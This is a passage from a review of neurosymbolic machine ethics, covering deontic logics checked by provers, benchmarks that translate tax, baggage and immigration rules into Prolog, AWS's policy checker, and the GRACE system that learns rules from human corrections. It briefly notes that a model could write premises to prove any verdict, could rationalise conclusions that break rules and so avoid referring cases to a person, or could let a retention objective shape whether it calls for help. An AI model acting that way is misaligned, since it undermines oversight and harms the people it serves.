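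The last rule and the patient's confusion are enough to make treatment obligatory. But the formula contains nothing about precedence or undercutting. It links the lack of autonomy directly to the duty to treat, so the two principles in the premises are not needed. An auditor who deleted the principle about wellbeing would expect the verdict to change, but under this formalisation it would stay the same.

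The first rule also remains in force, because the patient is still refusing. If the refusal is a settled fact, factual detachment yields an actual obligation not to treat, and the Carmo-Jones system allows both obligations to hold at once. Farjami and colleagues used Isabelle to prove only that treatment was obligatory, so the proof does not establish the point of the original explanation, that the refusal has lost its force. They acknowledge that the logic was not really designed for undercutting, and regard GPT-4o's solution as a sign that a language model can extend a logic beyond its usual interpretation.

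### Results on 103 arguments

For the test, the researchers built a dataset called Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning (BENR). Of its 103 items, 47 contain patterns typical of bioethical reasoning. Twelve of these have only one relevant reason, three involve an undercut, 19 involve conflicts within or between principles, and 13 are about euthanasia. The other 56 items cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and relations between concepts such as obligation and permission.

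They tested GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both of them now long out of date. An explanation counted as a success if Isabelle verified it within three revisions:

| Logic | GPT-4o, all items | GPT-4o, bioethics | DeepSeek, all items | DeepSeek, bioethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 39.81% | 12.77% | 42.72% | 14.89% |
| KD | 77.67% | 76.60% | 76.70% | 68.09% |
| DDLE | 51.46% | 38.30% | 60.19% | 53.19% |
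| Carmo-Jones | 74.76% | 82.98% | 61.17% | 65.96% |

KD with GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, verifying 80 items, only three more than the Carmo-Jones system. Its lead came from the 24 items about relations between concepts, where it verified 22 and the Carmo-Jones system verified 15. Many of these items test principles built into KD, such as that nobody may omit what is obligatory. The Carmo-Jones system did better on bioethics, verifying 39 items to KD's 36.

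First-order logic did best on common sense, where GPT-4o verified eight of ten items with it and five with KD. Farjami and colleagues conclude that the right logic depends on the domain. This is plausible, but ten items is a small sample, and the results fit the conclusion less well than they suggest. They list default reasoning among the domains where the other three logics do better than first-order logic, but with GPT-4o first-order logic beat DDLE there, 71% to 65%.

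Some attempts failed only because of syntax errors. With DeepSeek, 19.4% of attempts in the Carmo-Jones system and 16.5% in DDLE ended in such errors, compared with 3.9% in first-order logic. GPT-4o's rate was 5.8% in the Carmo-Jones system and lowest in KD, at 1.9%. A newer model would probably write all four notations more reliably, so the differences between the logics could shrink.

The study compares logics with one another but not with a language model working alone. On standard logic benchmarks, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that adding a solver improved the results of models like GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by less than 2% over step-by-step prompting. If the same is true of moral arguments, the main benefit of a prover today would be a proof that people can inspect.

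### Supplying the missing premise

The system can have a high success rate without reasoning well about ethics. When a proof fails, the prover identifies the gap and the model writes a premise to fill it. A premise stating that the hypothesis is true if the facts are as described will always fill the gap. GPT-4o's first revision of the fever case in KD came close to this by adding that treatment is obligatory once saving the patient's life matters most and the refusal no longer counts against it.

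The same method could support the opposite verdict. If the hypothesis were that the doctor ought not to treat the confused patient, the proof would fail at first, and the model could then add the premise that doctors must never treat anyone who is refusing, whatever their state of mind. Isabelle would accept this premise as readily as the other. A language model might not generate it because of its moral judgement, but that judgement would then have prevented the error without any help from the prover.

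BENR can't show how often this would happen, because every item pairs a hypothesis with an explanation meant to support it. To measure that, researchers would need to include hypotheses that do not deserve support and count how many the system proves. Logic-Explainer's test had a similar limitation, since all its statements described wrongful acts. Farjami and colleagues say they are interested in what explains a decision, whatever it is, and make no moral claim about how their cases should be decided.

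The objection does not apply to every success. On the bioethics items, GPT-4o made an average of 0.74 revisions for each explanation that passed in the Carmo-Jones system, so at least ten of the 39 must have passed exactly as the researchers wrote them. For the rest, the premise came from a model that had been given the conclusion it had to reach.

Completing an argument can still be useful, because people rarely state every premise of a moral argument and can only dispute the missing ones once somebody writes them down. A doctor who reads that life-saving treatment takes precedence over a non-autonomous refusal may ask about a patient who refused the same treatment in writing before the fever began. The rule has no exception for such a patient. Adding one is difficult because the Carmo-Jones system applies a duty to every narrower set of cases in which fulfilling it is still possible. A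 new rule against treating patients with written refusals would therefore create a second duty without cancelling the first. DDLE can represent the exception, since the best worlds in which a patient has refused in writing may differ from the best worlds in which a patient is only confused. But DDLE was one of the logics in which GPT-4o failed to complete the original argument.

People who formalise arguments by hand add premises too. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller used LogiKEy to check the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and wellbeing. Benzmüller and colleagues report that the pair had to add axioms, including one that freedom and wellbeing are necessary for any purpose, and that the provers helped them find and repair minor problems in the argument. Like GPT-4o, they were working towards a known conclusion, but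 they could check their premises against Gewirth's text, while GPT-4o had only the failed proof step and a few sentences about a patient.

### When the logic decides what counts as proved

The difference between GPT-4o's 40% with first-order logic and 78% with KD reflects how easily it wrote usable formulas in each notation. It doesn't mean that KD can prove moral arguments that first-order logic can't, since a standard translation turns any valid KD argument into a valid first-order argument that refers explicitly to worlds. The level of detail probably mattered as well. With the first-order prompts, GPT-4o had to specify events and the people involved in them, while with the KD prompt it reduced an action to a letter. Using letters leaves fewer ways for two descriptions of the same act to fail to match, but it also gives an auditor less to check in the proof.

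Some differences between the logics are moral, however. Axiom D rules out dilemmas in which someone has two conflicting duties and does wrong either way. Philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas exist, so anyone who uses KD takes a side. The Carmo-Jones system allows them. In this respect, choosing a logic is like ranking the rules in Dana's case, but the choice is harder to notice because it is in an imported file rather than in the list of norms.

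Farjami and colleagues hope that future systems will select or combine logics according to the task. Such a system would need a better criterion than the success rate, which favours any logic that proves too much. The consistency check detects the extreme case, in which the premises contradict each other and everything follows. It would not detect Jones's duty to rob a bank, because that duty creates no contradiction in the Carmo-Jones system.

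## Turning written rules into programs

Every design with a solver relies on a language model to turn ordinary sentences into formulas or code. Laws and company policies are a better test of this step than moral arguments, because they are already written down, and lawyers and clerks can usually agree on what they imply for a simple case. People often disagree about the right verdict in a moral argument, so there is no agreed answer to check the program against.

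### Statutes translated case by case

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks from US tax law, an airline's baggage policy, state housing law and immigration appeals. Some tasks require calculating an amount, such as the tax someone owes or the total cost of a trip with baggage. The others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claim about someone's taxes follows from the statute. The prompt includes the relevant rules, which for tax law are about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

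A model can answer directly or write a Prolog program for a solver to run. If it writes a program, it has to encode both the rules and the facts again for every case. Nair and colleagues instead translated each policy once and reused the program.

One of the shorter tasks is about dependents, the family members a taxpayer supports. Alice has a son, Bob, who meets the conditions of section 152(c)(1) for 2015, which make him her "qualifying child". Bob has a son, Charlie, who meets them too. The model has to decide whether section 152(b)(1) applies to Bob in 2015. Dou and colleagues summarise that section as treating a qualifying child as a dependent. Without its comments, the core of their reference program is:

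```
dependent(Child, Taxpayer, Year) :-
    qualifying_child(Child, Taxpayer, Year),
    \+ married_joint_return(Child, Year).

section_152b1_applies(Individual, Year) :-
    dependent(Individual, _Someone, Year).

qualifying_child(bob, alice, 2015).
```

The sign "\\+" means "cannot be proved". As printed, the program never declares *married_joint_return*, so the solver, SWI-Prolog, would stop with an error instead of treating the missing fact as false. Once someone adds a declaration, the solver can show that the section applies to Bob by looking for someone whose dependent he is. It finds that he is Alice's qualifying child, fails to prove that he filed a joint tax return with a spouse, and derives that he is her dependent. The program then prints "Entailment", which is the right answer.

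But the program misstates the law. Under section 152(b)(1), anyone who is a dependent is treated as having no dependents of their own, which is presumably why the case mentions Charlie. Nothing in the program has this effect. If someone added the fact that Charlie is Bob's qualifying child, the solver would derive that Charlie is Bob's dependent, when under the law he is not. Dou and colleagues accepted a reference program if it ran cleanly and gave the right answer, and human experts checked only a sample. A program with a wrong rule can easily pass that test on a yes-or-no question.

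### Direct answers against programs

Dou and colleagues report results for 251 hard tasks. The table gives three scores for each model, for answering directly, writing Prolog without examples, and writing Prolog after seeing worked examples. The first two columns show the percentage of correct amounts. The others show macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 50.

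| Model | Tax owed | Baggage | Tax claims | Immigration | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19 / 7 / 24 | 7 / 2 / 42 | 30 / 41 / 39 | 51 / 56 / 53 | 20 / 45 / 47 |
| o3 | 34 / 44 / 15 | 38 / 19 / 91 | 60 / 32 / 30 | 53 / 49 / 49 | 21 / 40 / 43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 / 44 / 33 | 28 / 40 / 52 | 54 / 20 / 29 | 72 / 66 / 61 | 18 / 41 / 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 / 28 / 17 | 30 / 3 / 78 | 26 / 16 / 24 | 58 / 52 / 38 | 17 / 33 / 41 |
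| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 / 22 / 22 | 6 / 6 / 86 | 70 / 44 / 29 | 7 / 63 / 63 | 32 / 45 / 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 / 1 / 3 | 18 / 1 / 28 | 61 / 17 / 45 | 46 / 33 / 32 | 30 / 46 / 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 / 10 / 9 | 1 / 0 / 43 | 68 / 53 / 49 | 52 / 43 / 38 | 25 / 40 / 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 / 9 / 1 | 13 / 5 / 23 | 67 / 27 / 38 | 53 / 36 / 24 | 26 / 44 / 39 |

All eight models did better with Prolog on housing law, but seven of the eight did better without it on tax claims, so neither approach is better overall. The margins of error are often 15 points or more in either direction.

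Giving models worked examples for baggage produced the biggest gains, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from 6% to 86%. The airline's policy is the same in every case, so the models could copy working code for much of it from the examples. This supports Nair and colleagues' approach of reusing one translation.

The comparison between the two routes is not quite fair because of how Dou and colleagues chose the hard tasks. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs for every task, and kept as candidates only the tasks on which at least one program failed. This puts Prolog at a disadvantage, along with the three models used for the selection. GPT-5.1 was not one of them, which could explain why it scored higher than GPT-5.2. Dou and colleagues instead conclude from its lead that better general reasoning doesn't carry over to these tasks. The selection may also explain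 why so many scores on yes-or-no questions are worse than guessing.

### Why the programs failed

The models' Prolog programs crashed or ran too long more often than their direct answers were unreadable. A small omission, such as the missing declaration in the program about Bob, is enough to cause such a failure. But a large share of the errors came from programs that ran and gave a wrong answer.

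Dou and colleagues compared failed programs with the reference programs to find out what had gone wrong. They looked only at tasks on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed every time. Without worked examples, the errors were:

| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Arithmetic | Programming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35% | 52% | 13% | none |
| Tax claims | 47% | 42% | 12% | none |
| Baggage | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
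| Immigration | 77% | none | none | 23% |
| Housing | 93.5% | none | none | 6.5% |

"Wrong rule" includes using the wrong section of a statute as well as misreading the right one. A typical factual error was recording the wrong filing status. "Arithmetic" includes some harder planning. In one baggage task, a business-class passenger with four heavy bags may check two of them free. To get the correct total of $1,166, the model must choose the two that minimise the fees. Leaving her 54-pound bag out of the free pair adds $70.

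A solver catches almost none of these mistakes, just as it didn't catch the missing word "violent" in Dana's case. Extra reasoning effort did not reliably help on the tax calculations either. Dou and colleagues also trained an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, to write better programs. With worked examples, its baggage score rose from 16% to 60%, but its score on tax owed stayed below 10%. Part of the training rewarded correct answers and gave a small partial reward to programs that crashed but used the right predicates. Programs that ran but gave a wrong answer got no reward, so a program that crashed could be rewarded more than one that ran.

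### From statutes to moral norms

These are legal and policy rules, and some of the difficulties would be smaller in ethics. "Do not lie" is one line long, so a model is unlikely to mishandle cross-references or apply the wrong fee schedule. Extracting facts is at least as hard, however, because a moral question usually comes as a story rather than as a completed form.

The biggest difference is that moral terms such as "serious harm" call for judgement. The immigration tasks come closest to requiring it. In one, someone posted a bond to guarantee that a foreign national would appear on request, and the foreign national did not appear. The guarantor is liable if the violation was "substantial", which under the rules in the prompt depends on the extent of the violation, whether it was intentional, and whether the guarantor acted in good faith and took steps to comply.

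The abridged reference program that Dou and colleagues print dismisses the appeal whenever the person did not appear. It would do so even if the failure to appear was accidental and in good faith, although the rules make both relevant. The verdict matches the official decision, but the program cannot weigh these factors as the rules require. Turning a moral rule about promises or loyalty into a program could leave out its most important considerations in the same way.

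Even careful translators can read a vague term differently. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". A solver found the combinations of facts on which two trees gave different verdicts, and a language model turned some of these into short scenarios. Trees with a similar structure still gave different verdicts on many cases. The models split about evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that categorises people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, a question on which legal commentators also disagree.

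The method relies on another language model to decide which conditions in two trees mean the same thing, and Vernie and Grabmair could not check how accurate it was. The method would still be useful for a norm base. A person who reads five versions of a rule about harm may find them all reasonable, but has to decide when shown a concrete case where the versions give different results.

### Reading "must", "may" and "not"

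A translator of norms also needs to recognise obligations and what follows from them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 640 short inference problems in 11 patterns, such as inferring a permission from an obligation, and another 480 that apply a general rule to a person. Some of the content was sensible, some contradicted common sense ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some was nonsense ("It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old.

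GPT-4o got 84% of the 640 problems right without examples and 97% with one example per pattern. It scored only 57% on the step from obligation to permission, yet it always accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Its accuracy was also higher on sensible sentences (94%) than on those that contradicted common sense (72%). This is a concern for a norm base, because a translator should encode a rule as written even if the rule seems odd.

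Some of the errors on permission are debatable. From a duty to look after your health, GPT-4o would not infer that you "can choose to" do so, on the grounds that a choice implies an option not to do it. Most people would agree. Ozeki and colleagues used "can choose to" as one of five ways to express permission, but in deontic logic a permission does not imply a free choice. A translator that uses the same symbol for permission and free choice would introduce an error that the solver cannot detect.

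The models also had trouble with invalid inferences. For example, Mia may be required to submit assignments if she is a first-year student. If she is not a first-year student, it doesn't follow that she is not required to submit them, because another rule might require it.

The word "must" can mislead a model into classing an everyday act as an obligation. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took 445 statements about everyday acts that they classed as involving no obligation, and asked six models whether each was "deontic". They then added words such as "must" or "ought to" and asked again. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original statements and 98% of the altered ones, and Llama-3.1-8B for 0% and 54%. "Must not" had a similar effect. People also reacted to these words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), their average rating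 for everyday statements rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

The wording of the question explains part of this. A sentence with "must" grammatically expresses an obligation, whether or not anyone actually has that obligation. When Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o's positive answers on the everyday statements fell to nearly zero, with or without "must". The word still affected other models' answers.

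The opposite error, missing a real duty, may matter more for norm bases. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the statements that described duties without a keyword. People often express duties without a "must", for example by saying that a father updates his children's emergency contacts at school. A model that relies on keywords would turn advice about umbrellas into a duty and leave out the father's. Four labelled examples and a request to reason first cut the average false-positive rate from 88% to 28%, with hardly any loss on real duties. In 110 scenarios where someone was unable to fulfil a duty, the keywords had no consistent effect.

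*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which facts would violate a rule, using the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In one version, the rule is that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. Four cards read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves", and the model has to choose the cards that need turning over to check for violations. The right answer is "blood" and "no gloves". Fewer than 10% of people solve an abstract version with letters and numbers, but people do better with rules like the one about gloves.

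So did all nine models that Abe and colleagues tested, on 80 problems of each kind. The table shows some of the results without examples:

| Model | Rules about what people must do | Abstract rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |

The difference may have little to do with obligation, because the abstract rules pair letters and numbers arbitrarily, while gloves and blood go together in real life. Weaker models tended to pick cards that repeated words from the rule and to overlook "not". Overlooking "not" would be a serious flaw when applying a norm base, since that word is often all that separates a duty from a prohibition. But three of the four models trained for reasoning scored nearly 100% on the rules about duties, so this part of applying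 a norm no longer seems to need a solver.

### A commercial policy checker

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a system of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with a company's written policy. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the policy.

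A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models extract its rules and variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Suppose a company's employees are eligible for parental leave if they work full-time and have been there for more than 12 months. An employee tells a chatbot that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and asks if they can take leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models independently translate the exchange into variables: *isFullTime* is true, *tenureMonths* is 18, and the chatbot's claim is that *eligibleForParentalLeave* is true. If enough translations agree, a solver checks the claim against the rules. Here it returns VALID, but it would return INVALID if the claim contradicted the rules, and SATISFIABLE if the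 claim could be true or false depending on missing facts.

The guarantee covers only the solver's step. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors, and advises customers who are sure of their rules to check the translation first when a result is wrong. Its confidence score is the share of translations that agree, so if all the models mistranslate a sentence in the same way, the score is still perfect. Customers choose how much agreement to require. A lower threshold produces more verdicts, but also more verdicts based on a wrong translation.

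The extracted rule can also cause problems. If a part-time employee asks the same question and the chatbot says yes, most readers of the handbook would call the answer wrong. As with the inference about Mia, people read "if" as "only if" when the context suggests it. A solver never makes that inference. The rule specifies only who is eligible, so the solver would return SATISFIABLE. For it to return INVALID, the policy would need another rule making everyone else ineligible.

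AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the result may be VALID. The system will probably list the fake note as something it could not translate, and AWS tells customers to treat such items as a warning. The checks report findings but do not block answers, so the customer's software has to act on the warning. A norm base with no way to represent whether a note is genuine would likewise permit the deception.

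### Newer models

The models that Dou and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and translation has improved a great deal since. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had recent models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one function for each box on a form. The test was whether the programs reproduced tax returns that accountants had prepared. Models could also repair their programs, using a separate set of returns with known values. The table shows the percentage of test returns that were completely correct:

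| Model | No program | One attempt | After general debugging | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| GPT-6 | 38% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |

GPT-6 translated the forms almost perfectly at the first attempt. It did far worse when it filled in the returns without a program, even with web search, which raised its score to 66%. So using a solver still helps the strongest models with long calculations. The figures in the first column are all multiples of 2% and the others are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the two methods were tested on different numbers of returns, but the gap in scores is too wide for that to matter much. Han and colleagues propose box-by-box repair, but ordinary debugging did better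 for both Claude models and Kimi K3.

Tax forms are unusually easy to translate into programs because they set out the law for ordinary taxpayers in small steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that models' translations usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, and that proving a translation correct is still an open problem. One partial solution is to compare several independent translations, as AWS does. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that researchers outside law have reached 99% soundness this way. It also proposes treating a conflict in a formalised statute as a sign of ambiguity that needs interpretation, and an empty result as a sign of a gap.

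Better models have therefore solved much of the problem where a rule has one correct reading. They can't do the same for a word like "harm". Vernie and Grabmair found that recent models disagreed about what the law means, and a more capable model would still have to choose one interpretation. Han and colleagues could repair their programs because they had tax returns with the right number in every box. To repair a moral program in the same way, people would first have to agree on the verdicts for a set of cases.

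## A rule base that grows from corrected cases

Even a perfect translation can't supply a rule that nobody wrote. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, GRACE, that starts with a few rules and adds more when a person objects to something it has done. It wraps around an existing AI agent, such as a chatbot. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible, the agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else.

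Jahn and colleagues use the example of TherapAI, a hypothetical language model that counsels patients, though they do not endorse the hasty use of AI in therapy. Professional codes can settle some questions in advance, such as confidentiality, but the researchers think no list of rules could cover everything that comes up in therapy.

### Reasons with priorities

The moral module uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which represents reasons for or against an action as defeasible rules called defaults. TherapAI starts with two defaults and a ranking. With readable names in place of the paper's symbols, they are:

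```
PRIVACY:  private(X)  → protect(X)
WISH:     wished(X)   → follow(X)

Ranking: WISH beats PRIVACY
```

X can stand for any piece of information or any wish. If a patient asks not to talk about their family, WISH produces a duty to avoid the topic. The ranking matters only when the two rules conflict, such as when a patient asks TherapAI to send their diagnosis to their sister.

To find out which duties hold, the module looks for a set of rules that contains every rule passing three tests, and no others:

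- The facts trigger the rule, meaning that its condition is true.
- The agent can fulfil the rule's duty together with the other duties in the set.
- No triggered rule with a higher priority demands something incompatible. If one does, it defeats the lower-ranked rule.

A defeated rule can still apply to the next patient. Defeat differs from the undercutting in the fever example, where the patient's refusal lost all its force. If two triggered rules clash and neither outranks the other, two different sets pass the tests, and the logic provides no way to choose between them.

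### What one correction changes

A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is private, so the facts trigger PRIVACY. They do not trigger WISH, because the patient hasn't asked for anything. The only duty is to protect the location, which prevents TherapAI from sending help, so it does nothing.

A moral advisor, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, then objects. The advisor has to name the action the system took, the type of action it should have taken, and the reason. Here, TherapAI did nothing, but it should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The module first checks whether it had already listed reporting as permissible. If it had, the fault would lie with the agent or the guard. It had not, so it adds a rule and ranks it above the rule that applied:

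```
HARM:  foreseeable_harm(X)  → report(X)

New ranking: HARM beats PRIVACY
```

The correction affects later messages differently. The last one in this table is an invented addition:

| Message | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." | Protect the location | Report the risk |
| The same, plus a request not to intervene | Protect the location and do not intervene | Report the risk or do not intervene |
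| "I'm going to the park." | Protect the location | Protect the location |

With the second message, HARM conflicts with WISH, and the advisor has not ranked them. The module lists both actions as permissible and leaves the choice to the language model.

The privacy duty also disappears in this case, because HARM defeats PRIVACY whenever the facts trigger both. Even if the language model respects the patient's wish and decides not to report, no rule stops it from giving the patient's location to an advertiser.

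Irrelevant details can affect what the system learns. Jahn and colleagues rank the new rule above every rule that the corrected case triggered. Suppose the first patient had added, "Please call me Sam." That would have triggered WISH, so the same correction would also have ranked HARM above WISH. TherapAI would then have to report the risk when a later patient asked it not to intervene, only because the first patient had mentioned a nickname.

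The new rule is also too broad. Suppose a patient plans to drink too much at a friend's party. A hangover is foreseeable harm, so TherapAI would have to report it. The advisor could object that TherapAI should have protected the patient's location because it was private, but this would rank PRIVACY above HARM and contradict the first correction. The advisor needs to cite a fact that distinguishes the two cases, such as the harm being minor. The module could then add a rule for minor harms and rank it above HARM, without affecting serious cases. Judges do something similar when they explain why a precedent does not apply.

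*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method and argues that it suits people because they naturally give reasons when they criticise someone. That seems right, but the first reason they think of may not teach the system the right exception.

### When two advisors disagree

Suppose TherapAI reports the risk despite the patient's request, and an advisor who prioritizes autonomy objects that it should have followed the patient's wish. In response, the module ranks WISH above HARM. When the same message comes in again, TherapAI does not intervene, and a second advisor objects that it should have reported the foreseeable harm. The module now also ranks HARM above WISH.

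Horty's definition of a ranking does not allow such a loop, but the algorithm that Baum and colleagues print has no step to prevent it, since it adds priorities and never removes any. If the module applied the three tests anyway, HARM and WISH would defeat each other, and HARM would still defeat PRIVACY. No rule would pass, so TherapAI would have no duty to report the risk, respect the wish or protect the location, even though two advisors had each insisted on a strict duty.

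Repeating either correction would not help, because the ranking already contains both priorities. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future research. A simple safeguard would be to reject any correction that creates a cycle in the ranking and ask the advisors to resolve the conflict, but someone would still have to decide how they should resolve it.

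### Whose judgements to combine

Voting is one obvious method. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that voting and similar procedures only move moral choices elsewhere. Someone must still decide whose judgements count, how to collect them and how to combine them.

Jahn and colleagues leave open who the advisor is. They suggest an overseer, a committee, a user, or a set of principles that the public has agreed on. With TherapAI, the user is the patient, who could teach the system never to report anyone. A panel of psychiatrists would probably teach it something else, and so might the company that runs the service.

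The method of combining judgements is also not morally neutral, because it can change which options are permitted. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a moderation system that has to decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. If historical importance takes priority over everything else, the system must leave the picture up. If the system instead adds up points for each option and permits any option with a positive score, it may permit both leaving the picture up and removing it.

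Voting can even recreate the loop. Suppose three advisors each have a consistent ranking:

| Advisor | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | WISH | HARM | PRIVACY |
| Ben | HARM | PRIVACY | WISH |
| Cleo | PRIVACY | WISH | HARM |

Two of the three panel members rank WISH above HARM, two rank HARM above PRIVACY, and two rank PRIVACY above WISH. The majority's ranking is therefore circular, even though each member's own ranking is consistent. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

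In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) suggests involving ethicists and starting with some reasons that many ethical theories support. This would help fill obvious gaps, such as the missing duty to report harm. It would help less when reporting harm conflicts with respecting a patient's wish, because ethicists disagree about that too.

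### When no rule applies

Until someone corrects the system, it needs a policy for cases its rules do not cover. It can treat the action as permitted, abstain or ask a person, or let the language model decide.

Permitting actions that no rule covers keeps the system useful, but someone may have to be harmed before it learns a rule. Dargasz describes a delivery robot that has not learned that a drowning person is a reason to attempt a rescue. It continues its delivery and learns the rule only if someone notices and objects. This risk is highest at the beginning, and the algorithm that Baum and colleagues describe starts with no rules.

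Abstaining can also be unsafe, since TherapAI's mistake was to do nothing. Asking a person takes time, which a patient on the way to the park may not have. It also requires somebody to be available, and people who get too many unnecessary questions may stop reading them carefully.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which a language model reasons about written governance rules and refers some cases to a person. The paper reports that, in a test on a business workflow, 95% of the model's compliance decisions were correct and it never referred a case unnecessarily. Both errors involved ambiguously worded requests. The model consulted the rules, then rationalised a conclusion that broke them. A model that does this is unlikely to refer the case, so the policy can fail where a person's judgement would be most useful. The test was also small, with only two errors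 to examine.

When permissible duties clash, GRACE lets the language model decide, which is fast and always produces an answer. Jahn and colleagues suggest that the model's choice could depend on how likely the patient is to come to harm and whether an intervention would succeed, two factors the ranking leaves out. But they also allow it to depend on the model's own objective. If that objective were to keep patients using the service, it could affect whether the model calls for help. The model's reasons would be as hard to audit as those of any unaided model, in the cases where the written rules give no guidance. Baum and colleagues instead had their system choose at random between unranked duties. This keeps the model's objective from influencing the choice, but two patients who send the same message may get opposite responses.

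For a therapy assistant, the best policy seems to be asking a person when there is time and, when there isn't, following an emergency procedure that people have agreed on in advance. The system could also retrieve similar past cases to show that person. But none of these policies would have helped with the first message about the park. Another rule still produced an answer, as in Dana's case without the rule about serious harm, so the module didn't detect a gap and didn't use the policy.

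### What the prototypes show

TherapAI is a thought experiment. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and one for language models. They give no results for either, and they leave evaluating how reliably agents follow the rules and how well the system learns from real human advisors to future work.

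Dargasz's thesis does contain results for the reinforcement-learning version. A simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water if the robot collides with them, and people walking along the shore may fall in too. Over 100 practice runs, the advisor, a program with fixed rules, taught the robot not to push people off the bridge, to rescue anyone in the water, and to put the rescue first if the two duties conflicted.

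In 1,000 test runs, the robot delivered every package. Somebody fell into the water in 631 runs, and the robot completed the rescue every time. The duties clashed in 44 runs, and each time it pushed the person off the bridge. It did nearly as well on a larger map with three bridges and four people, where somebody fell in during 577 runs and it completed 568 rescues. So the robot learned the rules and the ranking and acted on them, which is good evidence that the learning method works when an advisor is perfectly consistent and there are only two rules to learn.

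The ranking may not have been a good one. Dargasz compared the robot with one that learned only from rewards, including rewards for moral behaviour. The comparison robot waited for the bridge to clear and still rescued everyone, without pushing anybody. Dargasz replies that it had learned how long people took to drown in this particular simulation, which it could not rely on elsewhere. That is a fair point about the comparison, but a strict ranking would require the push even if the robot knew that it had time to wait. In another test, people in the water had a 30% chance of drowning at each step. The robot usually arrived too late, yet rescue kept its absolute priority, however small the chance of success. Dargasz accepts that the system should be able to account for such probabilities.

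The robot and the advisor also interpreted the same duties differently. The advisor expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the robot had learned only to avoid collisions. The advisor expected the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person. As a result, the advisor kept sending corrections even though the robot already had the right rules and ranking. The robot disregarded the corrections. An advisor and a language model could likewise agree that TherapAI must "report the risk" but disagree about whether giving the patient a helpline number is enough.

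The simulation also avoided the hardest part of matching rules to cases, because the robot's input included whether somebody was on the bridge or in the water. TherapAI would have to infer from a patient's words whether harm is foreseeable, and patients who are thinking of hurting themselves do not always say so. If it misses the risk, HARM will not apply, however many corrections have gone into the ranking.

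## Ethics ontologies and graphs of past dilemmas

An advisor who corrects GRACE turns one case into a general rule, which can be too broad, like the duty to report any foreseeable harm. A system can instead store the case itself and judge new cases by their similarity to settled ones. This method is called casuistry, a name that *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries. Modern scholars often rejected it as open to manipulation, since a clever casuist can usually find a convenient comparison. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), its supporters expect people to agree on particular cases even where they can't agree on broad principles.

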